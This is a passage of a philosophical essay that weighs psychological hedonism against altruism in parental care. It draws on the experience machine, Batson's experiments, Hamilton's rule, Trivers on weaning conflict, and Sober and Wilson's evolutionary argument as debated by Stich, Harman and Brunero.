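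Buscicchi concludes from work of this kind that the machine doesn't refute hedonism about the good life. The status quo objection is less helpful to someone who thinks people want only pleasure, because a person who turns down a lifetime of bliss to keep the life she is used to is not maximising her pleasure either. To explain her choice, the hedonist would have to say she doubts the machine will work or expects the change itself to be very unpleasant. The first explanation is quite plausible, because a promise of lifelong bliss is hard to believe.

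Matthew Silverstein offers the hedonist another defence in *In Defense of Happiness*. He argues that our desire for contact with reality is powerful because it has tended to make us happy. This may be true, but the origin of a desire doesn't settle what it is about. The same applies to a parent's concern that grew out of happy afternoons with her child.

These surveys also ask people about their own lives, so we can't tell from them how many parents would leave a child worse off in exchange for a pleasant false belief about that child.

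### The pain of making the choice

Let us suppose that some of the refusals are sincere, and that the people who refuse believe the machine will work. Sober has considered whether a hedonist could explain them by the anxiety people would feel before plugging in. Call the pain of this anxiety *a*, the later bliss *b*, and the total pleasure of an ordinary life *n*. If people want only pleasure, they should plug in whenever

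*b* − *a* > *n*.

Because the anxiety is brief and the bliss lasts a lifetime, entering the machine should give much more pleasure overall than refusing. If an ordinary life is worth 100 units of pleasure and the machine gives 1,000, the anxiety would have to take away more than 900 units to make refusal sensible. Nozick dismisses the anxiety as a few moments of distress.

The philosopher William Talbott suggested a variant that tests how bad a short spell of anxiety is. Suppose someone offers you 5,000 dollars to go through a few seconds of the same anxiety, with no machine at the end of it. Most people would presumably take the money. Since 5,000 dollars would bring far less pleasure than a lifetime of bliss, anxiety that doesn't stop people from taking the money isn't bad enough to explain why they turn down the machine.

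The hedonist has one more reply, which appeals to feelings at the moment of choice instead of future feelings. A mother finds it horrible to think of letting her child die in exchange for years of contentment, and she feels better as soon as she rejects the idea. On this account, she chooses the option that is less painful to think about, even if she will feel much worse later. The hedonist can say the same about anyone who recoils from the experience machine, and about Hutcheson's dying father.

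The hedonist could mean that the mother aims to stop the horror. She wants to feel better now, believes that deciding to let the child live will make her feel better, and decides for that reason. This is still hedonism, but it makes her very short-sighted, since she accepts years of grief to avoid a minute of horror. Parents aren't usually like that, since they sit through dental treatment to avoid toothache later. And if she only wanted relief, any quick way of getting it should do. Suppose we offer her a pill that would let her think calmly about the child's death, after which she could choose that death and live contentedly. The hedonist should expect her to take the pill. A mother who wants her child to live would refuse it, because she can see that she would choose the child's death once it took effect.

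The hedonist could instead mean that the horror causes her choice, whether or not she is trying to get rid of it. This is much more believable, but it means only that feelings move parents, not that parents aim at pleasure. An altruist can agree with that, because a mother's horror at the thought of her child's death may be an expression of her concern for the child.

Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, compares two people who want their fathers to be healthy. Alice wants this because she believes it will make her mother happy, and that belief guides what she does. Barry gets a warm feeling from the desire itself, and he needn't have any belief about the connection. Brunero argues that we learn what someone ultimately wants from the connections that guide her, as Alice's belief does, and that a causal link like Barry's can't tell us this. If the mother's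 choice brings her relief in the way that Barry's desire brings him a warm feeling, her relief doesn't show that she chose in order to get it.

The hedonist can still say that she has a belief about the relief and that it guides her unconsciously. He would then have to explain, as with the short-sighted mother, why she refuses the pill.

Some people find the hedonist's reply convincing because they assume that desiring something is the same as feeling uneasy without it, which would make every desire look like a wish to end one's own discomfort. Hutcheson answers that desire and uneasiness must be different things, since we talk about desiring to get rid of uneasiness. He adds that anyone who says we desire this has already accepted one ultimate desire, and has given no reason why there could not be another for someone else's happiness.

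### Batson's easy escape

Batson's experiments on helping test a simpler version of the hedonist's account. They give people who are distressed by someone's suffering an easier way to end their distress than by helping. No experiment could reproduce the case in which a parent chooses whether her child lives and then forgets the choice.

In an experiment Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, each student watched a young woman called Elaine, who was acting, receive what looked like painful electric shocks. When she became upset, the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew they could leave after the first two of ten rounds, and the others expected to have to watch all ten. Batson also tried to make some students feel more for Elaine by letting them think she shared their values and interests.

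Students who felt little for Elaine mostly left if they could, and were more likely to help if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, which fits the idea that they wanted to spare themselves. Students who felt more for her mostly offered to take her place even when they were free to leave. If they had only wanted to stop watching her suffer, leaving would have been much easier than taking the shocks.

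As Brunero reports, Sober and Wilson accept that experiments like this refute crude forms of egoism, but they object that the students may have helped because they wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. A student who leaves the laboratory no longer has to see Elaine suffer, but she may still feel guilty or have unpleasant memories later. The experiment therefore rules out only the wish to escape the sight of suffering. May considers this objection one of the most powerful criticisms of Batson's work.

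Even without the problem of guilt, we could learn little about parents from the result. If some of the students ultimately wanted to help Elaine for her own sake, then egoism is false as a claim about everybody. It wouldn't follow that a mother's love for her son works the same way, because Elaine was a stranger to the students, while a son's happiness affects his mother's for years.

An easy escape is also much harder to arrange for a parent. A student can walk away from Elaine and probably think about something else by evening. A mother who leaves her son's hospital room still knows that he is ill, and may be more frightened in the corridor than she was at his bedside. If she goes back in, she may be doing it for him or because she can't bear to be anywhere else.

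## Why natural selection favours parental care, and what that leaves open

Biologists can explain why parental care evolved without settling what motivates a mother to stay at her sick son's bedside. If a gene makes parents more likely to look after their children, and more of those children survive as a result, the gene will spread because many of the survivors inherit it. But care takes time and energy, and a parent who devotes all of both to one child may raise fewer in total. Biologists therefore also have to explain how much care selection favours, and for which children.

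### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the basic condition in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when

*rB* > *C*.

Here *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative will have because of the help, and *C* is the number the helper will lose by giving it. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a given gene in the helper is also in the relative because of their recent shared ancestry. For a parent and child it is ½, since a parent passes on half of its genes to each child. Behaviour that meets this condition raises the helper's inclusive fitness, which counts the helper's own offspring plus the difference the helper makes to the number of relatives' offspring, with that difference weighted by relatedness.

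We can apply the rule to the child who has fallen through the ice. Suppose the child has a 10% chance of surviving if nobody helps and a 90% chance if the mother does, and would have two children on average as an adult. Then *B* is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and *rB* is 0.8. Suppose also that the mother has no other children yet, would have three more if she lived, and runs a 10% risk of drowning. Then *C* is 0.3, and selection favours the rescue. If her risk were 30%, *C* would be 0.9 and selection would not favour the rescue.

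A mother on the shore doesn't do this calculation, and she doesn't need to, because selection can favour a tendency to panic and run if mothers with that tendency left more descendants on average.

Relatedness is ½ in both directions, so it doesn't by itself explain why parents do so much more for young children than young children do for them. The difference comes from *B* and *C*. Giving a toddler a meal may keep the child alive and leave the adult only somewhat hungry.

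Relatedness, as the rule uses it, measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to share a person's versions of the genes that vary. Genes that everybody already has don't count, because they can't become more common, whoever helps whom. So the rule doesn't imply that people should care equally for everyone, even though all humans share more than 99% of their genes.

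### Parental investment

The biologist Robert Trivers, in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972), defines parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving, and hence of reproducing, but reduces the parent's ability to invest in other offspring. Feeding and guarding the young count, and so does the material in an egg. Fighting rivals for a mate usually doesn't, because it doesn't help the offspring survive.

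Trivers measures the size of an investment by how much it reduces what the parent can invest in other offspring, not by the energy used or the benefit to the young. A bird that defends its brood from a predator may use little energy, but the investment is large because the bird might die. A father's hour of enjoyable play is a small investment if it takes nothing from his other children. Sear notes that the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock later broadened the definition, and many researchers now count any action that benefits an offspring and leaves the parent somewhat worse off.

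None of these definitions mentions love. Boise State University's *Parental Investment* distinguishes direct care, such as feeding and holding a child, from indirect care, such as getting food or defending a home. A man who defends his land because he is proud of it gives his children indirect care, whatever he feels about them.

Selection doesn't favour care from every parent either. According to Trivers, the male in the vast majority of species contributes only sperm to his offspring's survival. He can often leave more descendants by looking for another mate. But in phalaropes, which are wading birds, the female's investment ends when she lays her eggs, and the male broods them and looks after the chicks alone.

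### Why a mother and her toddler disagree about weaning

In 1974 Trivers used Hamilton's reasoning to argue that selection favours children who seek more care than their parents are selected to give. Weaning is the usual example. Another month of nursing helps the child but may delay the mother's next pregnancy and use food and energy that a later baby will need.

Another month of care raises the child's chance of survival by *B* and lowers its later siblings' chances by a total of *C*. The mother has a relatedness of ½ to each of her children, so selection on her favours the extra month when ½*B* > ½*C*, or *B* > *C*.

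The child has a relatedness of 1 to itself but only ½ to a full sibling. Selection on the child therefore favours another month when *B* > ½*C*, or *C* < 2*B*. So mother and child are in conflict whenever the loss to full siblings is between one and two times the benefit to the child.

The invented numbers below show how the disagreement starts and ends. In this example, as the child grows, each extra month of care raises its chance of survival by less and lowers its siblings' chance by more. Both effects are in percentage points.

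| Child's age | Benefit to the child (*B*) | Cost to later siblings (*C*) | Selection on the mother favours | Selection on the child favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 4 | More nursing | More nursing |
| 24 months | 6 | 6 | Neither | More nursing |
| 30 months | 5 | 7 | Weaning | More nursing |
| 36 months | 4 | 8 | Weaning | Neither |
| 42 months | 2 | 9 | Weaning | Weaning |

On these figures the conflict lasts for the third year of the child's life. If the later babies have a different father, the child's relatedness to them is ¼, and the conflict continues until the cost reaches four times the benefit.

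How this conflict appears in behaviour is less certain. *Parent–Offspring Conflict in Primates* (Maestripieri, 2002) reports an objection from primate researchers that mothers and offspring would both do better by agreeing on an amount of care than by fighting over it. *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict* (Godfray, 1995) describes widespread dissatisfaction with how few testable predictions the theory had made, though Godfray is more hopeful about newer models that try to predict how the conflict ends. We can use the algebra to work out when selection favours different things for parents and offspring, but not whether a toddler will have tantrums at thirty months or whether the parent or the child will get their way.

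It does show that selection would not have produced unlimited devotion to any one child, but this limit is not evidence that the devotion is selfish. A mother who weans a screaming two-year-old may do it for the sake of the next baby, or because she is exhausted and wants to sleep, and the effect on her descendants could be the same either way.

### Grief and reproductive value

The best-known attempt to connect parents' feelings with evolutionary costs is *Human Grief* (Crawford, Salter and Jang, 1989). The researchers asked a few hundred Canadian adults to imagine that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident, and to say which death would cause a parent more grief. The children ranged from one day to fifty years old. From these choices the researchers calculated a grief score for each of ten ages. The more people agreed on which of two deaths would cause more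 grief, the further apart the two scores were.

They compared these scores with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still be expected to have. It rises during childhood because some newborns die before they can have children. Suppose half of all newborns die before they are fifteen, and those who reach fifteen go on to have four children on average. A newborn's reproductive value is then two and a fifteen-year-old's is four. By thirty-five it may have fallen to one, since most of the person's children have already been born. In modern Canada nearly every newborn reaches fifteen, so the rise is much smaller.

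*An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, an essay in the online rationality collection Read the Sequences, reports that in the Canadians' answers, expected grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then began to fall. The correlation between expected grief and reproductive value, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.64 using Canadian reproductive values and 0.92 using those of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa.

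The essay infers that parents are not calculating their children's reproductive prospects, even unconsciously, because if they were, they would use Canadian figures. Selection shaped the feeling under conditions more like those of the !Kung, and it has stayed the same while conditions changed. The inference isn't quite conclusive, because an unconscious calculation could use out-of-date figures. But nobody has any reason to think parents make such a calculation. A feeling that grows as a child gets through the dangerous early years would have the same effect without one.

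The correlations call for some caution because each compares only ten ages, although hundreds of people took part, and two curves that both rise smoothly and then fall will often correlate strongly whatever caused them. The !Kung are also only one hunter-gatherer people, and we don't know how closely their births and deaths resemble those of our distant ancestors. There are also more ordinary explanations, such as that people may expect less grief for a day-old baby because its parents hardly know it, and less for a fifty-year-old because he has already lived much of his life.

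Another difficulty is that the participants were only imagining grief. They were predicting what some other parent would feel, and may have reported what they thought a parent ought to feel. Read the Sequences argues that imagined grief is the kind that matters to selection, since a parent who dreads losing a child can still protect it, while grief after the death comes too late. This is a good reply to part of the difficulty, but the participants were guessing at a stranger's grief, which is different from dreading one's own.

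Some studies have asked bereaved people about grief. Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a Child Dies*, used ratings by 263 parents who had lost a child, and found more intense grief for children who had been healthy. This fits the evolutionary account, since a healthy child had better prospects of reproducing, but the parents of a sick child may have done much of their grieving before the death. Segal and Bouchard (1993), in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, found that people who had lost an identical twin reported more grief than those who had lost a fraternal twin. Identical twins are more closely related, but they are also often closer companions.

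It is also unclear why selection would have left parents with so much grief. *Child mortality and parental grief*, a 2020 paper in *New Ideas in Psychology*, points out that grief greatly reduces the griever's own fitness and that child deaths were very common throughout human history. Perhaps grief is a side effect of the attachment that makes parents protect living children. Nesse (2005) considers a world without grief and says we do not know what harm the lack of grief would cause.

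So the study is better as an illustration than as proof. It shows how a feeling could follow reproductive value quite closely in people who neither know nor care what that is.

### When parents withhold care

If care evolved because it helped more offspring survive, we should expect it to depend on circumstances. Suppose a mother in a famine has a three-year-old and a newborn. If she divides her food and milk between them, each has a 30% chance of living, so she can expect 0.6 surviving children. If she gives everything to the three-year-old, that child has an 80% chance and the baby has none, so she can expect 0.8. Since she is equally related to both (½), selection would favour giving up the baby.

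The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to her newborn depends on her circumstances. A mother who is very young, has no one to help her, or has another infant too close in age is more likely to abandon the baby or hold back her affection. Hrdy draws partly on evidence from European foundling homes, where mothers left infants in enormous numbers. Mothers who give up their babies mostly do so soon after birth, before they have become strongly attached.

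Mandeville thought that a woman who kills one baby and later cherishes another must love out of self-love. Hrdy's work suggests instead that a mother's circumstances affect whether she comes to love a child. Once she does, she may love it for its own sake.

Stepchildren are a more disputed case. From the 1980s the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that young children living with a step-parent were far more likely to suffer abuse, or to die from it, than children living with both genetic parents. They argued that selection has given parents a concern for their own offspring that usually restrains them when a child is exhausting or infuriating, and that step-parents on average feel less of this concern. They did not claim that killing a stepchild is an adaptation.

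Critics have disputed the data. Stepfamilies differ from other families in more than relatedness, including the age of the adults. The philosopher David Buller argued that officials may be readier to record an injury as abuse when a step-parent lives in the house. This matters less for killings, which are harder to overlook, though officials can misclassify those too. Hans Temrin and colleagues found no raised risk of homicide for stepchildren in Sweden, but Daly and Wilson replied that they did find one in the same records after accounting for the children's ages. In Britain, Gavin Nobes and colleagues later found a much smaller difference than Daly and Wilson had, and attributed a good part of it to stepfathers being younger.

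Some difference in risk probably remains, but we can't infer much about ordinary step-parents from it. Suppose one genetic father in a million kills a young child in a given year, and the rate for stepfathers is a hundred times higher. Then 9,999 stepfathers out of 10,000 don't kill a child that year. Even if step-parents do care less on average, the missing genetic tie may not be the reason, since a stepfather often meets the child when it is already two or three and moves in because he loves its mother.

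### Caring for other people's children

Many people care devotedly for children who are not genetically theirs, including adoptive parents and parents who found out years later that they had taken the wrong baby home from a hospital. Parents can't detect genes, so they respond to cues such as a baby's cry, a familiar smell, or having held the child every day since birth. In the past, those cues usually identified a child who was genetically theirs.

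A ewe learns her lamb's smell soon after birth and drives other lambs away. Farmers have long used this to get orphaned lambs fed. A farmer may dress an orphan in the skin of a ewe's dead lamb, and the ewe then lets it feed.

A cue only has to be right often enough. Trivers mentions biochemical data, gathered by the anthropologist Henry Harpending, showing that about 2% of children among the Kalahari Bushmen, the wider group to which the !Kung belong, were not the offspring of their supposed fathers. A man there who simply became fond of the children his wife bore would have been caring for his own 98% of the time. Selection would have had little reason to give him anything more discriminating. The same fondness can attach a modern father to an adopted daughter, and his love for her need be no weaker because it evolved for another purpose. (Caring for a child may itself strengthen the attachment,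 which is a separate explanation of parental love.)

Human children have also long had more than two people looking after them. Hrdy calls those who help a mother with her children "allomothers". *It Makes a Village* (Cassar, Cristia and colleagues, 2022) cites her finding that adults other than the parents do between 25% and 85% of infant care, such as carrying, soothing and feeding, in essentially all cultures. Fathers provide about 1% of child care among the Alyawarre of Australia but nearly 16% among the Aka of central Africa. People unrelated to the child do little among the Maya but up to 30% among the Mardu, another Australian people.

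Shared care may have helped humans spread. Human babies have large brains and grow slowly, so they need a lot of food for a long time. With help, a mother could raise such children without waiting longer between births.

Hamilton's rule easily explains why grandmothers and older siblings help. A grandmother's relatedness to her grandchild is ¼, and once she is past having babies herself, helping does little to reduce her own reproduction. Help from non-relatives needs another explanation, usually that they get something in return. Cassar and colleagues studied this among 820 adults in the Solomon Islands, where 80% of the parents in their sample had help from non-relatives. Each participant received money to divide between themselves and people they knew. Mothers gave more to those who helped more with their children, even when the recipient would not learn who had sent the gift. Help a few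 times a week, rather than a few times a month, was associated with about 3.8% more anonymous giving.

This is evidence about how mothers treat their helpers, and it leaves open what the helpers feel. A neighbour who minds a baby every afternoon may have started because she wanted the favour returned, and may now be very fond of the baby. Repayment could explain why selection favoured helpers like her even if she doesn't think about it.

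### What selection does not settle

Trivers calls it mostly a waste of time to consider doctrines such as hedonism. He does so in *Review of Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's "Unto Others"*, which discusses their 1998 book on the evolution and psychology of altruism. He gives the example of a parent who jumps in front of a car to save a child. He says it is hard to see how she is choosing the more pleasant option at that moment, but easy to imagine how selection could favour what she does. He thinks it is no advance to add that she really wants to avoid years of guilt.

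Trivers is right that we can explain the jump without deciding what she wants. But selection could have produced the jump through a desire for the child's safety, a desire for her own relief, or both, and the same is true of the parent who went onto the ice. We would therefore need other evidence to show that the guilt explanation is wrong.

In their reply, Sober and Wilson point out that knowing which kind of selection was at work would not settle what motivates people. Selection for helping could produce people who help only for their own satisfaction, and selection for behaviour that serves the individual could produce people who really care about others. Their case for altruistic motives in parents depends on how reliably each motive works, not on Hamilton's rule.

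Read the Sequences goes further than the evidence allows when it says that parents care about children for the children's own sake, and not for their reproductive contribution. The second claim is surely true of nearly all parents, but it doesn't establish the first. A father who has never thought about his genes might still want his daughter to be well only because he can't bear it when she isn't.

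## The evolutionary argument that parents want their children's welfare for its own sake

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson think evolution can help us decide whether a father wants his daughter to be well for her own sake, or only to avoid his own distress when she isn't. They argue that, among our ancestors, a father who cared about his daughter directly would have looked after her more reliably than one who cared only about his own feelings, so selection is unlikely to have produced parents who are pure hedonists.

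Parental care suits this argument because hardly anyone doubts that selection shaped it. Biologists disagree about whether organisms ever lower their own fitness to help others. Stich points out in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006) that the argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because parents who look after their young usually raise their own fitness.

We can set the argument out in steps:

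1. Selection shaped the way human parents care for their children, and human parents care partly because of what they want.
2. Parents want their children to do well. Either this desire is ultimate, or parents have it only as a means to pleasure and relief.
3. Both arrangements were available to our ancestors, and the first used no more energy than the second.
4. Parents with an ultimate desire for their children's welfare give care more reliably than parents without one.
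5. Other things being equal, selection favours the more reliable arrangement.
6. So human parents probably have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare.

Sober and Wilson call their case provisional, and it is at most an argument about what is likely.

### Three kinds of parent

Sober and Wilson treat a desire as a rule that turns beliefs into actions. As Brunero reports, a parent with the hedonistic rule does something if and only if she believes it will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain. A parent with the altruistic rule does something if and only if she believes it will do the most for her children's welfare. A pluralistic parent has both desires.

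A mother who followed only the altruistic rule would never eat a meal or see a friend except for her children's benefit. Sober and Wilson don't believe anyone is like this. They compare the two simple rules to find out what an altruistic desire would add, and they conclude that parents are pluralists.

Sober and Wilson compare the hedonistic and altruistic rules on availability, energy use and reliability. Selection can make a trait more common only if some members of the population already have it, so an ancestor who couldn't think about its offspring's welfare could not have started to want it. But a hedonistic mother also has to think about her child's welfare, because she can't be upset that her son is ill unless she notices that he is. She must also be able to want him to get better, even if only to relieve her own distress. An altruistic mother needs the same abilities, so Sober and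 Wilson see no clear difference in availability or energy use, and the choice between the rules depends on reliability.

### Why caring directly might be more reliable

Their first principle about reliability is that, under certain conditions, it is better to respond to the thing that matters than to a sign of it. Suppose a gardener wants to water her beans only when the soil is dry. She can feel the soil or look at a rain gauge. Feeling the soil is more reliable if the gauge is sometimes misleading about the soil and she judges dryness by touch at least as well as she reads the gauge. If her fingers are numb with cold, she may do better with the gauge.

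An altruistic parent acts when she believes that her child needs help. A hedonistic parent acts when that belief makes her feel bad, so her care also depends on how closely her feelings follow her beliefs. Sober and Wilson think it very unlikely that her feelings would follow perfectly, so she will sometimes know that her child is in trouble and not be upset enough to help.

The second principle is that two ways of producing a response are more reliable than one, provided they don't usually fail together. A gardener who waters the beans whenever either the soil or the gauge suggests they are dry will miss fewer dry days. Likewise, concern for her child may move a pluralistic parent to act on a day when her own distress is too weak to do so.

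The following numbers are invented to illustrate the two principles. Suppose that when her child is in danger, a parent notices with probability 0.95. If she notices, she feels distress with probability 0.9. Each motive, once active, leads her to help with probability 0.9.

| Parent | Calculation | Chance that she helps | Dangers missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.855 | 145 |
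| Hedonistic | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 | About 0.77 | About 230 |
| Pluralistic, with independent motives | 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.19) | About 0.93 | About 68 |

In the last row, 0.1 is the chance that the altruistic motive fails once she has noticed the danger, and 0.19 is the chance that the hedonistic one does (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). She fails to help only if she misses the danger or both motives fail.

The result depends heavily on some assumptions, including that the two motives are equally good at producing action. Terror may well make a parent act when a calm wish for her child's safety would not. If distress always led her to help, the hedonistic parent's chance of helping would rise to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, the same as the altruist's. If the altruistic motive were also a little weaker than in the example, the hedonist would be more likely to help.

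Another assumption in the example is that a parent feels distress only after noticing what is wrong. But a scream in the night can upset a father before he has any belief about what is happening. His feelings may then respond to the problem sooner than his beliefs do, and may get him to the cot when he would otherwise have slept through.

The pluralist's advantage depends on the motives failing independently, but both may fail when a parent is drunk or exhausted. If the altruistic motive failed only when the hedonistic one did, having a second motive would add nothing, and the pluralist's chance of helping would again be 0.855.

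Finally, the table counts the dangers a parent misses but not the times when she helps and would have left more descendants by holding back. Hamilton's rule limits the care that selection favours. A mother who runs to one child at every whimper has less time for the others. A pluralistic parent gives more care than either of the simpler ones, so she may sometimes give too much, just as the gardener who trusts both signs will sometimes water wet soil.

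### Future pain and current pain

Stich thinks that Sober and Wilson describe the hedonistic parent too briefly, and he replaces their description with two more detailed models. In all his models, the parent sees that her child needs help, works out the best way to give it, and wants to take that action because she wants to do whatever will help her child most. This last desire is ultimate for an altruist, but for both hedonists it is a means to maximising pleasure and minimising pain. The two hedonists form the desire in different ways.

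According to *future-pain hedonism*, the parent believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't do what helps her child most. She need not feel anything yet. A father who sees his daughter heading for a busy road can act on this belief, just as he pays a bill to avoid a fine.

According to *current-pain hedonism*, a parent helps her child because the child's trouble makes her feel bad and she believes that helping will stop the feeling. She also has to know that she feels bad and why. If she thought her lunch had caused her churning stomach, she would treat her stomach instead of helping the child.

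In the hedonist's account, the parent at the ice wanted both to end her terror and to avoid later grief and guilt. But a parent can have one of these motives without the other. Suppose a mother has taken a tranquilliser before a flight and feels perfectly calm when her son starts to choke on a peanut. If she acts only to end distress she already feels, she has little reason to help him. We would still expect her to help, so current-pain hedonism can't explain every case. Future-pain hedonism can easily explain this one, because the mother knows how she would feel once the drug wore off.

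Sober and Wilson direct their argument at current pain but think it works equally well against future pain. Stich notes that the point about unreliable feelings doesn't apply to future pain. A future-pain hedonist doesn't have to be distressed before she acts, so the calculation no longer includes the 0.9 for distress. She instead needs a belief about how she will feel. If she always has that belief when she needs it, her chance of helping is 0.855, and the altruist no longer has an advantage.

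### Fear, ice cream and damaged hearts

Stich finds most of the argument from reliability weak, even against current-pain hedonism. The link between a parent's beliefs and her feelings will certainly fail sometimes, but people constantly depend on such links. When someone believes she is in danger, she becomes afraid, and the fear helps her escape. Selection could in principle have given us an ultimate desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, without fear. It gave us fear, so we would need some special reason to think that it didn't rely on feelings for parental care.

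Sober and Wilson also say that a hedonistic parent's feelings must have the right strength. A mother has to get more pleasure from her children's doing well than from chocolate ice cream or a head massage, or she will neglect them for these things. They think this would take some "tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear needs the same adjustment. A person who meets a tiger on the path has to be much more afraid of the tiger than of stubbing her toe as she runs, and natural selection produced that difference. He also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that an altruistic parent has many other ultimate desires, so selection would have to adjust the strength of her concern for her child too.

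I think Stich is right that a mechanism can involve feelings and still be reliable enough to evolve. But fear is a poor example of hedonism. Someone who runs from a tiger wants to get away from it, and she wouldn't be satisfied with a pill that calmed her but left her in danger. Similarly, a child's danger could distress his mother, and the distress could give her an ultimate desire to save him. The comparison with fear helps to show that parental care can depend on feelings, but hedonists and their opponents can both accept that.

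Stich's third reply addresses the claim that two motives are more reliable than one. He accepts that a backup usually makes a system more reliable, but says it also has drawbacks. People have only one heart and one liver, though they may die if either fails. Engineers leave out backups too, as the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* showed. To show that selection would have favoured pluralism, Sober and Wilson would need to establish that the extra reliability outweighed the drawbacks, and they estimate neither.

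If a hedonistic mother already wants her child to be well as a means to relief, also wanting this for its own sake might take very little new machinery. A second liver, by contrast, would be a large organ that needs its own blood supply. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody has measured the resources a second motive would require.

### Could a parent learn that caring doesn't pay?

Stich takes Sober and Wilson's remaining argument much more seriously. A father whose baby has colic walks her up and down for hours every night, and he feels wretched whether he does it or not. If he wanted to comfort her only to relieve his own distress, he should gradually stop wanting to, because people generally lose interest in a means once they learn that it doesn't get them what they want.

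Stich points out that whether the father keeps wanting to help his daughter depends on how he explains his disappointment. If he decides that he chose the wrong way to comfort her, he will try another and still believe that helping her makes him feel better. He might lose his desire to help only if he gives up that belief. But he could give it up for many reasons, including bad ones, such as a friend persuading him that guilt is an illusion and that he will get over it in a week.

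Losing the belief that care will make them feel better would do much more harm than occasionally failing to feel upset. A hedonistic parent who isn't upset on one occasion will probably be upset the next time, but one who loses the belief has no reason to give any care at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hedonistic parent has a 2% chance each year of losing the belief for good. Over fifteen years, about 26% of such parents would lose it (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Selection would have acted strongly against them if other parents had a desire for their children's welfare that didn't depend on beliefs about their own feelings.

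Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but he rejects it because it assumes that a parent's expectation of feeling better or worse is an ordinary belief, which she can revise in light of her other beliefs. Psychologists and philosophers also describe belief-like states that people can't easily revise, which Stich calls *sub-doxastic states* (roughly, "below the level of belief"). Noam Chomsky and his followers think that people speak and understand their language by using grammatical rules held in such states. A speaker can be completely mistaken about the grammar of her language and still speak it just as well. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke similarly hold that young children have innate "core beliefs" about physical objects and number, which still affect how people perform in experiments even after they have learned theories that contradict them.

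A mother might have a fixed state of this kind that represents that she will feel bad unless she does what is best for her child. Like a belief, it would combine with her desire to avoid pain to produce a desire to help, but no amount of disappointment could remove it. Sober and Wilson had said that a hedonistic parent's desire to help would last only if an "unalterable illusion" trapped her. Stich replies that selection may have produced such an illusion, since some illusions help people leave descendants. He concludes only that reliability gives us no reason to think parents aren't hedonists.

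The mother Stich describes may not be a hedonist. Suppose good evidence convinces her that helping her son will never make her feel better, but the fixed state keeps her wanting to help him just as much. She then has the desire without the belief, as she would if the desire were ultimate. Stich calls the desire instrumental because it comes only from her desire to avoid pain and a state that links her pain to her son's welfare. A defender of hedonism can add that one part of her mind never stopped believing in the link. Whether we call her a hedonist therefore depends partly on whether we count a state as a belief when she can't notice it and no evidence can change it.

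Fixing the link is also not enough to make her a reliable parent. If all she ultimately wants is to feel as good as possible, she must expect the pain of neglecting her child to outweigh any pleasure that neglect would allow. A fixed expectation of mild regret would not keep her at home with a sick child on the night of a party. So the state must fix a high estimate of the pain, and she must keep to that estimate even after she learns from experience that it is too high.

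With that addition, the hedonist can even explain the mother who, in the choice she afterwards forgets, would accept years of grief so that her child could live. She would choose his life because she can't shake the expectation that choosing his death would feel worse, although she knows it would not. But a mother who puts her child first whatever she learns about her own future pleasure behaves just like an altruist. The hedonist has made his theory fit the evidence by giving up nearly all the predictions that distinguished it from altruism.

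### Can a hedonist always copy an altruist?

Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, argues that Sober and Wilson's objection to psychological experiments undermines their own evolutionary argument. They say that such experiments cannot refute hedonism, because a hedonist can always explain the results by some feeling that people wanted to have or avoid. To show that a hedonist can always do so, they would need a general procedure for turning any account of a person's motives into a hedonistic one. But a hedonist could apply that procedure to Sober and Wilson's altruistic parent and get a matching hedonistic parent, and their evolutionary argument would then fail.

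Brunero makes a similar objection using an example he calls EGO-ALT. This father follows the altruistic rule of always doing what he thinks is best for his children, but he has the desire behind the rule only because it spares him guilt and gives him warm feelings. Brunero argues that selection can act on motives only through behaviour, so if this father behaves exactly as an altruist would, both kinds of father were equally likely to evolve. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, Brunero asks why psychologists couldn't detect the difference in an experiment.

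Sober and Wilson have a fairly good answer to that question, because a difference can be too small for an experiment to detect and still matter to selection. Suppose that altruistic parents leave 1% more surviving children each generation than hedonistic ones, and that children inherit their parents' type. Altruists would go from 1% of the population to 99% in a little over 900 generations. But a psychologist would need roughly 20,000 parents in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing those who help 85% of the time from those who help 84% of the time. She would also have to sort the parents by motive first, which is what she is trying to find out.

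So Sober and Wilson can avoid Harman's dilemma by claiming only that hedonists have an explanation for every experiment so far, not that every possible altruist must have a hedonistic copy that is equally reliable and needs no more resources. The evolutionary argument then depends on whether a good enough copy was possible, and Stich's fixed state is the most detailed suggestion of how it could have been.

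The father in Brunero's example is supposed to care about his children only because caring brings him warm feelings. If he would stop caring on a day without those feelings, he is less reliable than an altruist, and if he would go on caring, it is hard to see how he cares only because of them. Brunero could reply that the feelings never fail, but that is a large assumption.

Brunero doesn't think that hidden rewards of this kind threaten altruism. Sober and Wilson compare people "hooked" on the pleasure of helping to a heroin addict who can get his drug only by helping others and is clearly not an altruist. Brunero replies that the addict acts on a belief that helping will get him heroin. Barry got a warm feeling from wanting his father to be healthy, but he needed no such belief.

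This reply doesn't work as well against Stich. His fixed state links the child's welfare to the parent's pain, and it does guide her, much as the addict's belief guides him. But the addict would stop helping as soon as he learned there was no more heroin, while Stich's parent would keep helping no matter what she learned.

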